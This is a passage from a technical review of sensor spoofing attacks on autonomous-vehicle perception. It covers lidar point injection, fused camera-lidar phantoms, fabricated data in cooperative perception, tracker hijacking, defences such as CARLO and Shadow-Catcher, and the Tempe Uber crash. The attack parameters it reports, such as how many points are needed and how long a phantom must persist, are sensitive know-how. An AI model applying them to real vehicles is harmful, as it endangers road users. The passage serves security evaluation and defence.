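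The large-scale test covered three detectors that used only lidar and four that combined it with a camera, and all seven were vulnerable. An attack generally needed fewer than 20 points if the attacker chose the best distance, and random clusters worked about as well as points arranged like a car. These results reflect the best of many tries for each car. The test tried about 75 million combinations of scene, number of points and distance.

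They also checked whether a tracker would accept the false detections. In a recorded scene with a car 35 metres away, they injected ten clusters over two seconds, each closer to the attacked vehicle than the last. The tracker accepted eight of the detections and predicted a collision in just over one second. In a motorway scene, five clusters placed progressively farther away made the car ahead appear to accelerate. An adaptive cruise control system could then speed up towards the real car.

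The final test used Apollo, which runs separate detectors for each sensor and combines their output. When Hallyburton and colleagues injected points in front of a car that Apollo was following, Apollo reported a new object nearby and braked to a stop in its lane, even though its image-based part still detected the car. The researchers altered recorded data, ran Apollo on it offline and then replayed its commands in a simulator. The test therefore shows Apollo's decision to brake, but the braking didn't affect the sensor data Apollo received afterward.

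The physical evidence is more limited. Hallyburton and colleagues placed their laser device behind a parked car and moved the false points to various distances, but their target was a stationary VLP-16, a lidar whose pulses are easy to predict. Timing randomisation might be a weaker defence against this attack than against one that forms a detailed car shape, because this attack needs only a few loosely arranged points. However, the clusters they used were much more compact than the 1.5-metre timing errors of the RoboSense Helios would allow. The experiments do not show which effect matters more.

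A sensor that measures distance independently could expose the mismatch. A stereo camera, for example, could do this if the attacker can't also shift its distance estimates and the system compares the two distances directly.

### Making both sensors report the same phantom

The frustum attack needs a real car in the scene. Khan and Hasan ask whether an attacker could create a phantom on an empty road by deceiving the camera and lidar together. They propose projecting an infrared pattern that the camera records as an object while injecting lidar points at the same position. An early-fusion system would attach the false visual features to the false points, so the data from both sensors would indicate an object.

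They tested this on data, not on physical sensors. They inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians into KITTI camera images and matching clusters of points into the lidar files, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the right class with a confidence above 0.5 and the box overlapped the intended position. Overall, 342 of 400 attempts succeeded, or 85.5%:

| Phantom object | Successful attempts | Success rate | Mean confidence |
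|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83.0% | 0.56 |

Many of the pedestrian detections only just passed the threshold. Their median confidence was 0.56, so at least half would have fallen below a threshold of 0.6.

A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the camera. Khan and Hasan describe their system as an early-fusion pipeline that uses PointPillars, but standard PointPillars is a lidar-only detector. They report no test with the lidar points inserted and the image unchanged. Earlier injection studies achieved similar success rates against PointPillars with lidar points alone, so the points may account for most or all of the 85.5%. The result is therefore weak evidence that fusion fails when the sensors agree on a phantom object.

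Khan and Hasan acknowledge that a physical attack would be harder. If the lidar completes ten scans per second, the attacker has about a tenth of a second to deliver both signals. The attacker would also have to keep them aligned as the car moved, which requires estimating the relative position of the car's camera and lidar. Bright sunlight could also wash out the infrared pattern. Khan and Hasan leave a test with real equipment to future work.

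### Phantom objects sent by another vehicle

In cooperative (or collaborative) perception, a car also receives sensor data from other vehicles by radio. This helps it detect road users hidden behind a building or a lorry, but it also lets a dishonest participant create a phantom object without interfering with the car's own sensors. Encryption and digital signatures don't prevent this attack, because the attacker falsifies the data before signing and sending it.

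*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks on three kinds of shared data. If vehicles share point clouds, the attacker calculates where its own lidar beams would have hit a car at the chosen spot and replaces the real points with these, so the false points follow the lidar's geometry. If vehicles share feature maps, the intermediate numbers inside the detector, the attacker needs white-box access and adjusts the numbers to raise the phantom's score. If vehicles share finished boxes, the attacker sends a false one.

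A useful attack has to be ready before the next scan. Zhang and colleagues prepared each change using the previous scan and then shifted it to the phantom's new position, which gave them about a tenth of a second. They tested 300 simulated scenarios with three to five cooperating vehicles:

| Shared data | Attack success rate | Average confidence | Phantoms detected by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
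| Point clouds | 86.0% | 0.38 | 83.8% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 0.71 | 83.4% |
| Boxes | 98.7% | 0.99 | 80.8% |

The success rule was very loose, since any overlap between the reported box and the intended one counted. The low average confidence for shared point clouds suggests that a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard many of those phantoms.

When vehicles shared boxes, attempts to hide a real object succeeded only 0.3% of the time. A real object stays in the combined list if one honest vehicle reports it, but simply combining the lists does not remove a false box. Sharing more detections therefore protects well against missed objects but not against false ones. The same is true of late fusion between a camera and a lidar.

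Zhang and colleagues also used recordings from three real vehicles on a test track. In one scenario, a car was turning right while the attacker was stopped on another road, more than 30 metres away. At that distance, they could not use shared point clouds to place a phantom directly in front of the car, so they created a moving phantom vehicle that would cross its path. The phantom appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. With shared feature maps, they could place an obstacle directly ahead, and it appeared in 92% of frames.

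Their defence requires each vehicle to share a simple map of the ground, marked as free, occupied or unknown. If the detector reports a vehicle where an honest participant has observed free space, the system raises an alarm. The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but the table shows rates of about 81% to 84% for phantom objects. The false alarm rate was below 3%.

The defence requires at least one honest vehicle that can see the phantom's position. In the simulations, honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the attacked car, but coverage could be lower on a road with few cooperating vehicles. When Zhang and colleagues added delays between the vehicles' scans, the defence identified about 60% of false boxes if it corrected for the delays and only 35% if it didn't. These false boxes included the detector's ordinary mistakes as well as the attacks. The defence can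 also raise an alarm without identifying which vehicle is sending false data, especially if honest vehicles are not in the majority.

Attackers can adapt to such checks. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that evades anomaly detection while changing the reported positions and headings of objects in a sequence planned to cause unsafe driving. It also proposes a defence that examines individual objects to better detect these small, local changes.

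## Why detectors accept phantom objects and how they can be rejected

A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points to the 64-beam lidar that recorded the KITTI dataset, but the optimised attack on Apollo needed only about 60. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, this gap exists because every detector must recognise real cars that return very few points, but doesn't check whether a car at the reported position should have returned more.

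### Real cars that return few points

Distant cars and cars partly hidden behind a nearer object return few points. Both are common in training data, and a detector that ignored them would be dangerous.

Sun and colleagues took the lidar points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved each set to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor. They did the same with 100 cars more than 30 metres away. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN detected every moved car. In 99.5% of cases, the confidence score changed by less than 10% for the partly hidden cars and by less than 7.5% for the distant ones.

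A solid car could not produce either kind of data. If only 38 points come back from a car 6 metres away, something must be blocking the rest of it, but the scans contain no such object. If the widely spaced points of a distant car appear at 6 metres, many pulses must have passed through the gaps between them and hit the road behind.

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that these networks mostly combine information from neighbouring points or cells. An object that hides part of a car may stand many metres in front of it, so the network learns to infer the whole car from the visible part without relating that part to the obstruction. Designers also want the network to recognise a car wherever it stands. PointRCNN, for example, measures points relative to the centre of each candidate box, which removes most of the information about distance.

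### Copying a partly hidden car

An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the detector, by copying the points of a partly hidden car. Sun and colleagues took such point sets from KITTI, or generated them from a 3D model of a car, and digitally added them to about 15,000 scans. When a set had more than 60 points, the detectors reported a vehicle at the chosen spot in over 80% of cases. By comparison, 20 patterns optimised against Apollo 5.0 all failed on the other two detectors.

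They also injected two patterns, of 140 and 47 points, into a real lidar in the laboratory and added the recorded points to KITTI scans. The success rates were 87.7% for Apollo, 98.1% for PointPillars and 74.9% for PointRCNN. These results are reasonable evidence that the attack works despite small errors in the injected points, though they come from only two patterns.

Better training did not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues attacked versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN saved at different stages of training, the attack succeeded more often as the detectors became more accurate. They then retrained both detectors on scans that contained sparse phantoms. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but average precision also fell by more than 10% on the hardest real cars, which include heavily hidden ones that are sparse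 in the scan, like the phantoms.

### Nine newer detectors in ATLAS

The detectors in those tests date from 2020 or earlier. ATLAS, the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests nine configurations of newer designs on recordings of 195 drives from Waymo's dataset. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, and a simulated attack switches on or off every 32 scans, so each phantom lasts about 3.2 seconds.

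For the injection tests, Zhang and colleagues created phantoms by copying the points of real vehicles and placing them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. Each phantom had 100 to 200, 300 to 500, or 500 to 1,000 points, and either kept a fixed distance from the moving car or stood still on the road. The three point ranges and two types of motion made six settings. The simulation follows the lidar's beams, so a phantom blocks the real points behind it and a nearer object can block the phantom.

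For the removal tests, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, aimed at a real vehicle. The removal rates come from earlier physical experiments. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six settings of each attack, with the detectors in order of their accuracy on unaltered data (mean average precision):

| Detector | Scans used | Accuracy without attack | Injection success | Removal success |
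|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 14–50% | 50–99% |
| MSF | 4 | 74.7 | 13–46% | 53–100% |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 14–54% | 54–99% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 12–37% | 71–100% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 12–34% | 73–100% |
| CenterPoint | 4 | 69.1 | 12–45% | 59–94% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 7–33% | 74–99% |
| LoGoNet | 1, with camera | 68.6 | 11–37% | 68–100% |
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10–32% | 77–100% |

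More accurate detectors tended to be better at resisting removal attacks, which hide real objects, but worse at resisting injection attacks, which add phantom ones. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by their resistance to each attack, and the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87). Single-scan CenterPoint, the least accurate detector, was among the most resistant to injection and the least resistant to removal.

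The main cause may be the number of scans rather than accuracy, however. DSVT is almost as accurate as the best detectors, but it uses one scan and its highest injection rate is 37%. Four-scan CenterPoint is much less accurate and reaches 45%. The clearest comparison is within CenterPoint, where going from one scan to four raised the highest injection rate from 32% to 45% and lowered the lowest removal rate from 77% to 59%. Merging the points of successive scans gives a stationary car more points, and would do the same for a stationary phantom. The four multi-scan results are not independent, because MSF and PTT start from boxes proposed by four-scan CenterPoint.

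The strict matching rule, which requires an IoU of at least 0.7, may also contribute to the pattern. A detector that places boxes more precisely will meet this threshold more often, even if a less precise detector reports just as many phantoms. The same precision makes removal look less successful, because a surviving box is more likely to match the real vehicle. Results under a looser rule would show how much of the pattern depends on the threshold.

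The attack left the camera images unchanged, but they gave LoGoNet little protection. Zhang and colleagues explain that its fusion method uses the images mainly to enrich the lidar data and does not check whether the two agree.

Raising the confidence threshold would remove only some of the phantoms. According to the main text of the ATLAS paper, at least 20% of detected phantoms scored above 0.7 for most detectors and settings, whereas a figure caption gives at least 25%. Both figures are percentages of detected phantoms, not of all attempts. PHiM was an exception, with most of its scores below 0.4 when the phantom kept a fixed distance from the car.

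### Memory or pasted-in training objects

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations, one of which concerns how detectors use earlier scans. Most detectors find candidate objects in the current scan before using earlier ones, so a false object enters the detector's memory with little checking and can influence later results.

The timing of the errors confirms that the current scan matters most. In a removal test of four-scan CenterPoint, the attack's success rate rose from zero to about 47% when the current scan was attacked, and to about 90% once all four scans were. When the next clean scan arrived, the rate fell to about 15%, although three of the four scans were still corrupted. PTT's rate fell similarly, from about 85% to 10%. Old scans therefore do relatively little to correct a bad current one, but a phantom also doesn't last long after the attack stops.

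The other explanation is how detectors are trained. To give a detector more examples, developers commonly copy the points of a labelled object from one training scan and paste them into another. A pasted car may stand where a nearer object should hide it, or have road points behind it that a real car would block. It is still labelled "car", so training rewards the detector for accepting something very like point injection.

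To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues built a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) and added it to PHiM, which processes each scan sector by sector. LOT predicts which areas should contain objects, compares the prediction with the incoming data and filters out doubtful cells before PHiM looks for boxes. With LOT, removal attacks succeeded less often in all six settings, by up to 4.6 percentage points. Injection attacks succeeded more often in five settings and 0.6 points less often in the sixth. The paper reports an increase of about 3 points for injection attacks, but the average in its table is about 2.4.

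Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors building up in memory cannot fully explain the vulnerability, since LOT works within a single scan and injection still became more effective. They see this as support for the training explanation. The argument is plausible but indirect. LOT was trained to predict across neighbouring sectors, so the test reveals little about memory of earlier scans. LOT also raised PHiM's accuracy on unaltered data from 49.0 to 54.3, and a more sensitive detector might report more phantoms for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues did not run the more direct test, which would be to train the same detector with and without pasted-in objects and attack both versions.

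They also did not check the benchmark against real spoofing hardware, which they name as important future work. The results are therefore better evidence of detectors' relative weaknesses than of how often an attack would succeed on the road, especially against a lidar with timing randomisation.

### Checking for empty space inside the box

Since detectors do not learn the physics of occlusion reliably, a separate program can check it after detection. CARLO, the defence that Sun and colleagues proposed, starts from the fact that light cannot pass through a car. It divides the reported box into cells 25 centimetres wide and traces the beams through them. The share of free cells is

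f = (cells that a beam has crossed) / (all cells in the box)

A box 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high has 16 × 8 × 6 = 768 cells. If beams cross 600 of them, f is 0.78, so most of the box must be empty. A real car stops the beams at its near surface, leaving most of its interior unseen. In KITTI, the values of f for real cars and phantoms did not overlap, even after allowing for errors in the reported boxes.

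This calculation took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a whole lidar scan. CARLO therefore begins with a quicker check that counts points in the wedge of space defined by the lidar and the box:

g = (points behind the box) / (points in front of, inside and behind the box)

A phantom with 60 points, another 240 behind it and none in front has a g of 0.8, while a real car with 1,000 points and another 50 behind it has a g of about 0.05. Points from the road can make the two harder to distinguish, so CARLO uses g to decide the clear cases and computes f only for the rest. This reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

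CARLO reduced the mean success rate of the copied-car attack from about 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were phantoms, and the few real vehicles among them were all at least 40 metres away. It also slightly improved PointPillars on unaltered data by removing ordinary false positives, such as a flower bed reported as a car.

Sun and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. An attacker can't easily remove free space, but might make the detector report a smaller box, so that free cells make up a smaller share of it. Their search for such an attack failed, but it could only rotate the whole pattern of points or move it nearer or farther. An attacker who can place points individually might do better.

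CARLO works less well on pedestrians. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2021) placed the points of 60 real pedestrians 6 metres ahead, once in full and once reduced to 60 points each. The free-space value was zero for most pedestrians in both groups, because a pedestrian's box is small and mostly full of points. The check based on points behind the box also gave overlapping values for real and false pedestrians.

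### Giving the detector the lidar's own view

Sun and colleagues also built the missing physics into the detector with sequential view fusion (SVF). SVF arranges the points by the horizontal and vertical angles of the beams to produce a front view of the scene from the lidar's position. In this view, a hidden car lies right next to the object that hides it, even if they are 20 metres apart on the road.

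SVF first uses the front view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. It then adds this probability to the point's data and passes the point cloud to an ordinary detector. The order matters because two existing designs that combined the front view with other views in parallel were as vulnerable as plain PointPillars. In those designs, the other views dominated the result.

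The mean attack success rate with SVF was about 2.3%. When Sun and colleagues optimised phantoms to look like vehicles in the front view, the average probability stayed below 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles, though this search was also limited to moving the whole pattern. SVF requires retraining the detector and reduces its accuracy. On KITTI's moderate category, average precision fell from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% for PointRCNN.

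### Checking the shadow behind the box

Shadow-Catcher looks for the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object should leave behind it. To see how dependable these shadows are, Hau and colleagues first checked 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows behind 597 of the 607 labelled objects (98.3%). Most of the exceptions were directly in front of another object, as when a person stands in front of a parked car.

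For each reported box, the program finds the sides of the shadow by drawing lines from the lidar past the box's outer corners, and calculates the shadow's length from the object's height. It then examines a 20-centimetre-high layer above the road in this region, where the lidar would normally record the ground. Taller layers worked less well because they included branches and signs.

A real shadow can still contain a few stray points, so Shadow-Catcher weights each point by its position. The weight w is 1 for a point immediately behind the object on the shadow's centre line and decreases towards the far end and the sides. For T points, the anomaly score is

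score = (Σw − T · w₀) / (T · (1 − w₀))

where w₀ is the smallest possible weight. Suppose w₀ is 0.25. A single point in the far corner scores 0, and a single point on the centre line just behind the object scores 1. A point halfway along and halfway out has a weight of 0.5 and scores 0.33. The program treats a shadow as suspicious if the score exceeds 0.2.

Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 scans with false cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, each made of at most 200 points. It flagged 94% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. It missed some phantoms because they lay in front of areas where the lidar had recorded no road anyway, and it flagged some real objects because points from a larger object behind them fell in their shadow. The test used the correct boxes for all objects, so it did not measure the effect of badly placed boxes from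 a detector.

An attacker could exploit shadow checking by adding points behind a real car, making the car look like a phantom and causing the defence to delete it. To counter this, Hau and colleagues added a second stage that measures how the points in a suspicious shadow are clustered. Points from the road behind a phantom usually form many dense clusters, whereas a few injected points do not. The second stage distinguished the two with about 96% accuracy, and an attacker who knew exactly how it worked typically needed about 200 points to deceive it.

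That number was reassuring in 2021, but is less so now that researchers have injected thousands of points into older lidars. Hau and colleagues also set the reliable range of their check at 10 metres, because farther away 200 points would be enough to imitate both an object and its shadow. In KITTI, a real car returns an average of 2,040 points at 5 to 10 metres but only 405 at 15 to 20 metres. The phantoms in ATLAS are 15 to 20 metres away and have up to 1,000 points, so neither their density nor their shadow would necessarily look wrong.

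CARLO has the same limit. Sun and colleagues accept that if an attacker can inject around 1,500 well-placed points, there is arguably no way to tell from the points that the object is a phantom, and the car should brake.

An empty region can also suggest an obstacle that isn't there. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search for shadows that no reported object explains and use them to locate obstacles hidden from the detector. This helps against hiding attacks, but Shadow Hack has since shown that a mirrored sheet can produce an empty patch without an obstacle. A driving system that infers obstacles from shadows would therefore need other evidence of the object before braking.

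### Checking the parts of an object

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exorcising "Wraith"* that fixed density rules are too crude, because a real car hidden behind another can be close to the sensor and still have few lidar points. They therefore trained a small network on examples to distinguish real objects from phantom ones.

The network, called the local objectness predictor, works on squares of ground 1 metre wide. For each square, it takes the points above the square, including their distance from the lidar, and predicts whether those points belong to a real object. Training requires no new labels because the boxes in an ordinary dataset already show which squares overlap an object. When the detector reports a car, the predictor checks each square under the box, and the defence rejects the car unless more than half of them pass as part of a real object.

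The predictor works because most attacks raise the score of the whole box without making its parts resemble those of a real car. In most tests, it removed at least 70% of the phantom cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy.

That comparison seems hard to reconcile with CARLO's original results, in which only 5.5% of attacks succeeded. But Xiao and colleagues tested CARLO's two checks separately with fixed thresholds, whereas CARLO combines them, and they included attacks it was not designed to detect. They also found that CARLO did better against the copied-car attack than against the others. The difference is a good reason to be cautious about any detection rate measured by a defence's own designers.

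Xiao and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the predictor and optimised phantoms against it and the detector together. Against PointPillars, the attack succeeded in about 45% of attempts without the defence and 12.5% with its strongest version. The rates were 8.6% and 3.3% for PointRCNN, and roughly 12.5% and 5.8% for PV-RCNN. The attack was weak against these two detectors even without the defence, so the PointPillars result is more informative.

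In a simulator, adding the predictor to Apollo 6.0 cut the rate at which the copied-car attack produced a phantom from 53.7% to zero, and the extra processing took about 9 milliseconds per scan. Apollo braked to a stop in under a second in 2 of 15 trials without the defence and in none of 15 with it. The detection result is strong, but the two-trial difference in braking could easily be chance.

More recent defences each tend to address one kind of phantom. BBValidator, from 2025, deletes boxes that contain almost no points, and MirrorGuard, from 2026, deletes boxes caused by reflections. Neither provides a general check of whether a detected object could be solid.

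### Consistency over time

How long a phantom has to last depends on the tracker. Xiao and colleagues describe a typical camera-based system that runs at 30 frames per second. It creates a track after 6 consecutive detections (0.2 seconds) and deletes one after 60 consecutive misses (2 seconds), so getting a phantom accepted takes a tenth of the time needed to make the system drop a real object.

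These settings favour keeping objects, which is sensible for safety but also helps false-positive attacks. They filter out flickering phantoms but do little against those in ATLAS, which last 32 scans. The detectors that combined several scans were the most vulnerable to injection, so using more history is not a defence by itself.

A stricter check would test whether the object moves plausibly. At ten scans per second, the 35-centimetre shifts in the shapes that Sato and colleagues injected correspond to an apparent speed of 3.5 metres per second in alternating directions, which would be strange for a parked car. A tracker could treat this jitter as a warning sign, but the boxes of real objects with few points also jitter, and trackers normally smooth it out. A mirror phantom moves smoothly with the car's own reflection, so it might not jitter at all.

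Xiao and colleagues argue that the tracker's long memory compensates for their method's errors. If the predictor wrongly deletes a distant car in one scan, the tracker keeps tracking it, and they calculate a chance of less than 0.1% that the errors would continue for long enough to matter. That estimate would be too low if errors repeat, since a car half hidden behind a lorry may look equally suspicious in every scan. The tracker also can't preserve an object it has not yet accepted, such as a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind the lorry.

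### What a stricter filter costs

Every one of these checks sometimes deletes real objects, and making it stricter deletes more. Xiao and colleagues measured the cost by adding several defences to PointPillars and running it on unaltered KITTI data:

| Defence | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| CARLO's free-space check, lenient threshold (0.8) | 72.0% |
| CARLO's free-space check, strict threshold (0.6) | 67.9% |
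| Shadow-Catcher's anomaly score, threshold 0.2 | 50.6% |
| Local objectness predictor | 72.7% |

The complete Shadow-Catcher system would probably do better than this figure suggests. The version Xiao and colleagues describe deletes every object with a suspicious score and leaves out the second stage, which could restore some real ones. Even so, 0.2 is the threshold that Hau and colleagues recommend, and a filter that looked accurate in one test removed a large share of the real cars in another. The local objectness predictor improved the result slightly because it also removed ordinary false positives.

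Tests make it easy to underestimate how many real objects a filter deletes for each phantom it catches, because they contain far more phantoms than roads do. Suppose one in 10,000 detected objects is a phantom, and a filter catches 94% of phantoms but also deletes 6.9% of real objects. Out of 10,000 detections, it would probably delete the one phantom, along with about 690 real objects. CARLO's 99.5% figure has the same problem, because it comes from scans that all had a phantom added by the researchers.

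Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to accept a phantom object or to reject a real one. Xiao and colleagues consider it reasonable to lose a few real detections, mainly because the lost objects tend to be far away and the car will detect them again as it approaches. Hau and colleagues argue that SVF's lower accuracy on real objects may be more dangerous than the attack it prevents. The answer depends on distance and on what the system does with a suspicious box. Deleting a faint detection 60 metres away leaves time for another look, but deleting a pedestrian 8 metres away does not, and Shadow-Catcher and the predictor are meant to work at that close range.

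A system can also keep the suspicious object and delay its response until it has more evidence. That seems safer than deleting it, but a car travelling at 54 km/h covers 15 metres each second it waits.

### The delay before braking in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a precaution against false alarms can affect a real emergency, although no attacker was involved. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report.

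The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber's system still did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, between detecting an emergency and responding to it. During this second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact.

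The Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that by the time the system recognised the danger, its permitted braking could not have prevented the collision. But a second of braking at 7 metres per second squared reduces a car's speed by about 25 km/h, so braking without the delay could have made the impact considerably less severe.

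Uber removed the delay after the crash. A phantom filter that holds back suspicious detections for a second would reintroduce the same delay for every real pedestrian it wrongly flags.

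## How a phantom detection leads to braking or a swerve

A phantom object that gets past these filters is only a box in one scan. Before the car reacts, the tracker usually has to accept the box, the prediction stage has to predict that it will be in the car's path, and the planner has to choose a response.

### How a tracker accepts and drops objects

The tracker keeps a record of each object's estimated position and velocity, called a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the most common method in camera-based systems, and lidar trackers often work similarly. For each new frame, a Kalman filter (a standard method of combining a forecast with a noisy measurement) predicts where each tracked object should be. The tracker matches the new boxes to these predictions, usually by IoU, and moves each track part of the way towards its matched box.

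A box that matches no track may be a new object or an error, so the tracker creates a track only after the object has appeared in a set number of consecutive frames. It deletes a track after a set number of frames without a matching box. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 6 frames to create a track and 60 to delete one, at 30 frames per second.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector must succeed in more than 98% of frames to erase a track, because one failure in 60 frames restarts the count. If frames are independent, even a success rate of 59/60 would often not be enough, because the chance of succeeding in all of 60 given frames is only about 36%. With 90% success per frame, an attacker would wait an average of 9 frames (0.3 seconds) for 6 successes in a row, but about 5,600 frames (3 minutes) for 60 in a row.

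The difference is smaller in some trackers. Jia and colleagues also tested settings of 2 and 5 frames, because deployed systems often use lower values. The comparison applies only to objects that already have a track. If an attack hides a car from the moment it comes into range, no track exists yet, and the attack only has to interrupt the detections often enough to keep one from forming.

### When half the scans succeed

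Suppose a lidar tracker needs three consecutive detections, and an attack produces its phantom in 50% of scans. If the scans are independent, the chance that the phantom appears in all three given scans is 0.5³ = 12.5%. But over ten scans, or about one second, the chance of getting at least three detections in a row is about 51%.

Scans are rarely independent, because consecutive scans show almost the same scene from almost the same place. The same 50% could come from a phantom that appears in ten scans in a row and then in none of the next ten, because the car has moved out of the range where the attack works. The tracker would accept this phantom at the third scan. A phantom that appears in every other scan would also give 50%, but the tracker would never get three detections in a row.

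Shadow Hack's physical results resemble the first pattern, because PointPillars detected the phantom almost constantly at some distances and never at others. A phantom whose score stays near the confidence threshold would flicker more. A success rate averaged over many scenes is therefore a poor guide to whether a tracker would accept the phantom. The number of consecutive frames in which the phantom is detected would be more informative, but few attack studies report it.

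After the tracker accepts a phantom, the track can outlast the detections. If the tracker deletes a track only after 2 seconds without a detection, a phantom detected for 0.2 seconds could stay in its output for another 2 seconds. If the planner braked at 6 metres per second squared for those 2 seconds, the car would slow by 43 km/h. A planner that gives less weight to tracks without recent detections would brake less, but it would also respond less to a real pedestrian who briefly disappears behind a parked car.

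### Pulling a real track into the lane

Jia and colleagues' attack, tracker hijacking, exploits the tracker without creating a new track. It removes a parked car's box from the camera-based detector's output for a few frames and adds a false box slightly closer to the lane. The false box overlaps the car's predicted position enough for the tracker to match it to the car's existing track, so the tracker assigns the parked car a velocity toward the lane. When the real box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. The old track then continues into the lane, where there is no car, until the tracker deletes it.

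The attack was tested on 20 clips of recorded driving video. In ten, the aim was to move a parked car's track into the lane, and in the other ten, to move the track of a car ahead out of it. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. A single altered frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much noise the tracker expected in the detections. Erasing the car's box for three frames broke the track in at most about 25% of cases.

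This is strong evidence that a tracker's ability to fill gaps can also prolong an error. But the researchers altered the images digitally and counted an attack as successful if the real car no longer matched any track. They did not test whether an autonomous car would brake.

### How prediction can create a conflict

A stationary phantom in the car's lane can cause braking even if the system doesn't predict that it will move. A phantom beside the lane affects the car only if the system predicts that it will move into the car's path, or if the planner is unusually cautious about objects near the road.

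In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use expert judgement to map the conditions for an error to pass from one stage to the next. They describe two ways a phantom vehicle made with laser pulses can cause hard braking. A phantom directly ahead can cause it immediately if it is close enough, but they consider it difficult to inject one within 5 metres of a modern lidar. They think a moving phantom at medium range is more feasible. It only needs to appear often enough for the tracker to fill the gaps. The prediction stage can then extend its motion into the car's planned path.

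Their doubt about close phantoms applies to laser injection, not to mirrors, which have already made a real vehicle stop. The other route also has some support from the cooperative perception test described earlier, in which Apollo stopped for a phantom vehicle that was about to cross its path, although the false data came from another vehicle, not a laser.

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied prediction errors more directly. They placed objects around a parked car so that the lidar detector reported the car slightly out of position or facing the wrong way. The prediction stage then forecast that the parked car would drive into the path of the approaching vehicle. The car was real, not a phantom, but its predicted movement was entirely false.

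The latest frame has the greatest effect on the forecast. Lou and colleagues altered one of the five recent positions that the prediction model AgentFormer uses, and measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the other vehicle's planned path. Without an attack, the distance was 6.3 metres. It fell to 5.9 metres when they altered the oldest position and to 3.9 metres when they altered the newest. So although a tracker may need several frames to accept a new object, one bad frame can change the forecast for an object it already tracks.

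In tests of the attack on 100 recorded scenes, the forecast path crossed the vehicle's planned path in up to 63% of cases. This "collision rate" does not measure actual crashes. In a separate analysis of 400 planned paths, more than half changed to include sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. Lou and colleagues counted any sideways change of more than 1 metre as a lane change, so some of these may have been small adjustments within a lane.

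They also tested the attack with a real lidar. They drove a test car past a parked car at 5 or 10 km/h, recorded the data and then ran the driving software on the recordings, so the software never controlled the car. They counted a trial as a success if the planned path changed by more than 1 metre on average. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none of 10 when they placed the objects at random. Most of the illustrated examples show planned braking, and one shows a planned lane change.

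A check on whether the reported motion is physically possible could stop some of these errors. A car can't turn on the spot, and Lou and colleagues calculate the greatest heading change it could make between two frames as

Δh = v · Δt · tan(θ) / L

where v is its speed, Δt is the time between frames, θ is its maximum steering angle and L is the distance between its axles. With the steering limit and axle distance they use, a car moving at 5 metres per second could turn by at most about 18 degrees in a tenth of a second. If the reported heading reverses between scans, it must be wrong. The check flagged 44.5% of 400 attacked scenes and reduced the share of crossing paths from 40% to 25%. It missed many attacks because the heading often changed by a plausible amount.

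### Planners that stop for harmless objects

The planner can slow down for a tracked object, go around it, or ignore it if it is far away or outside the car's path. It also adds safety margins, which can make a harmless object an obstacle. If a lane is 3 metres wide, with boxes just outside it on both sides, and the planner keeps half a metre from each box, only 2 metres of the lane are usable. A car 2.1 metres wide doesn't fit, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked.

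In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for errors of this kind in two versions of Apollo's planner and one of Autoware's. They first wrote rules for when a planner should not give up a manoeuvre. For example, an object entirely off the road should not stop the car from following its lane. Their program then generated harmless objects, fed them to the planner and gradually changed them to bring the planner closer to breaking one of these rules.

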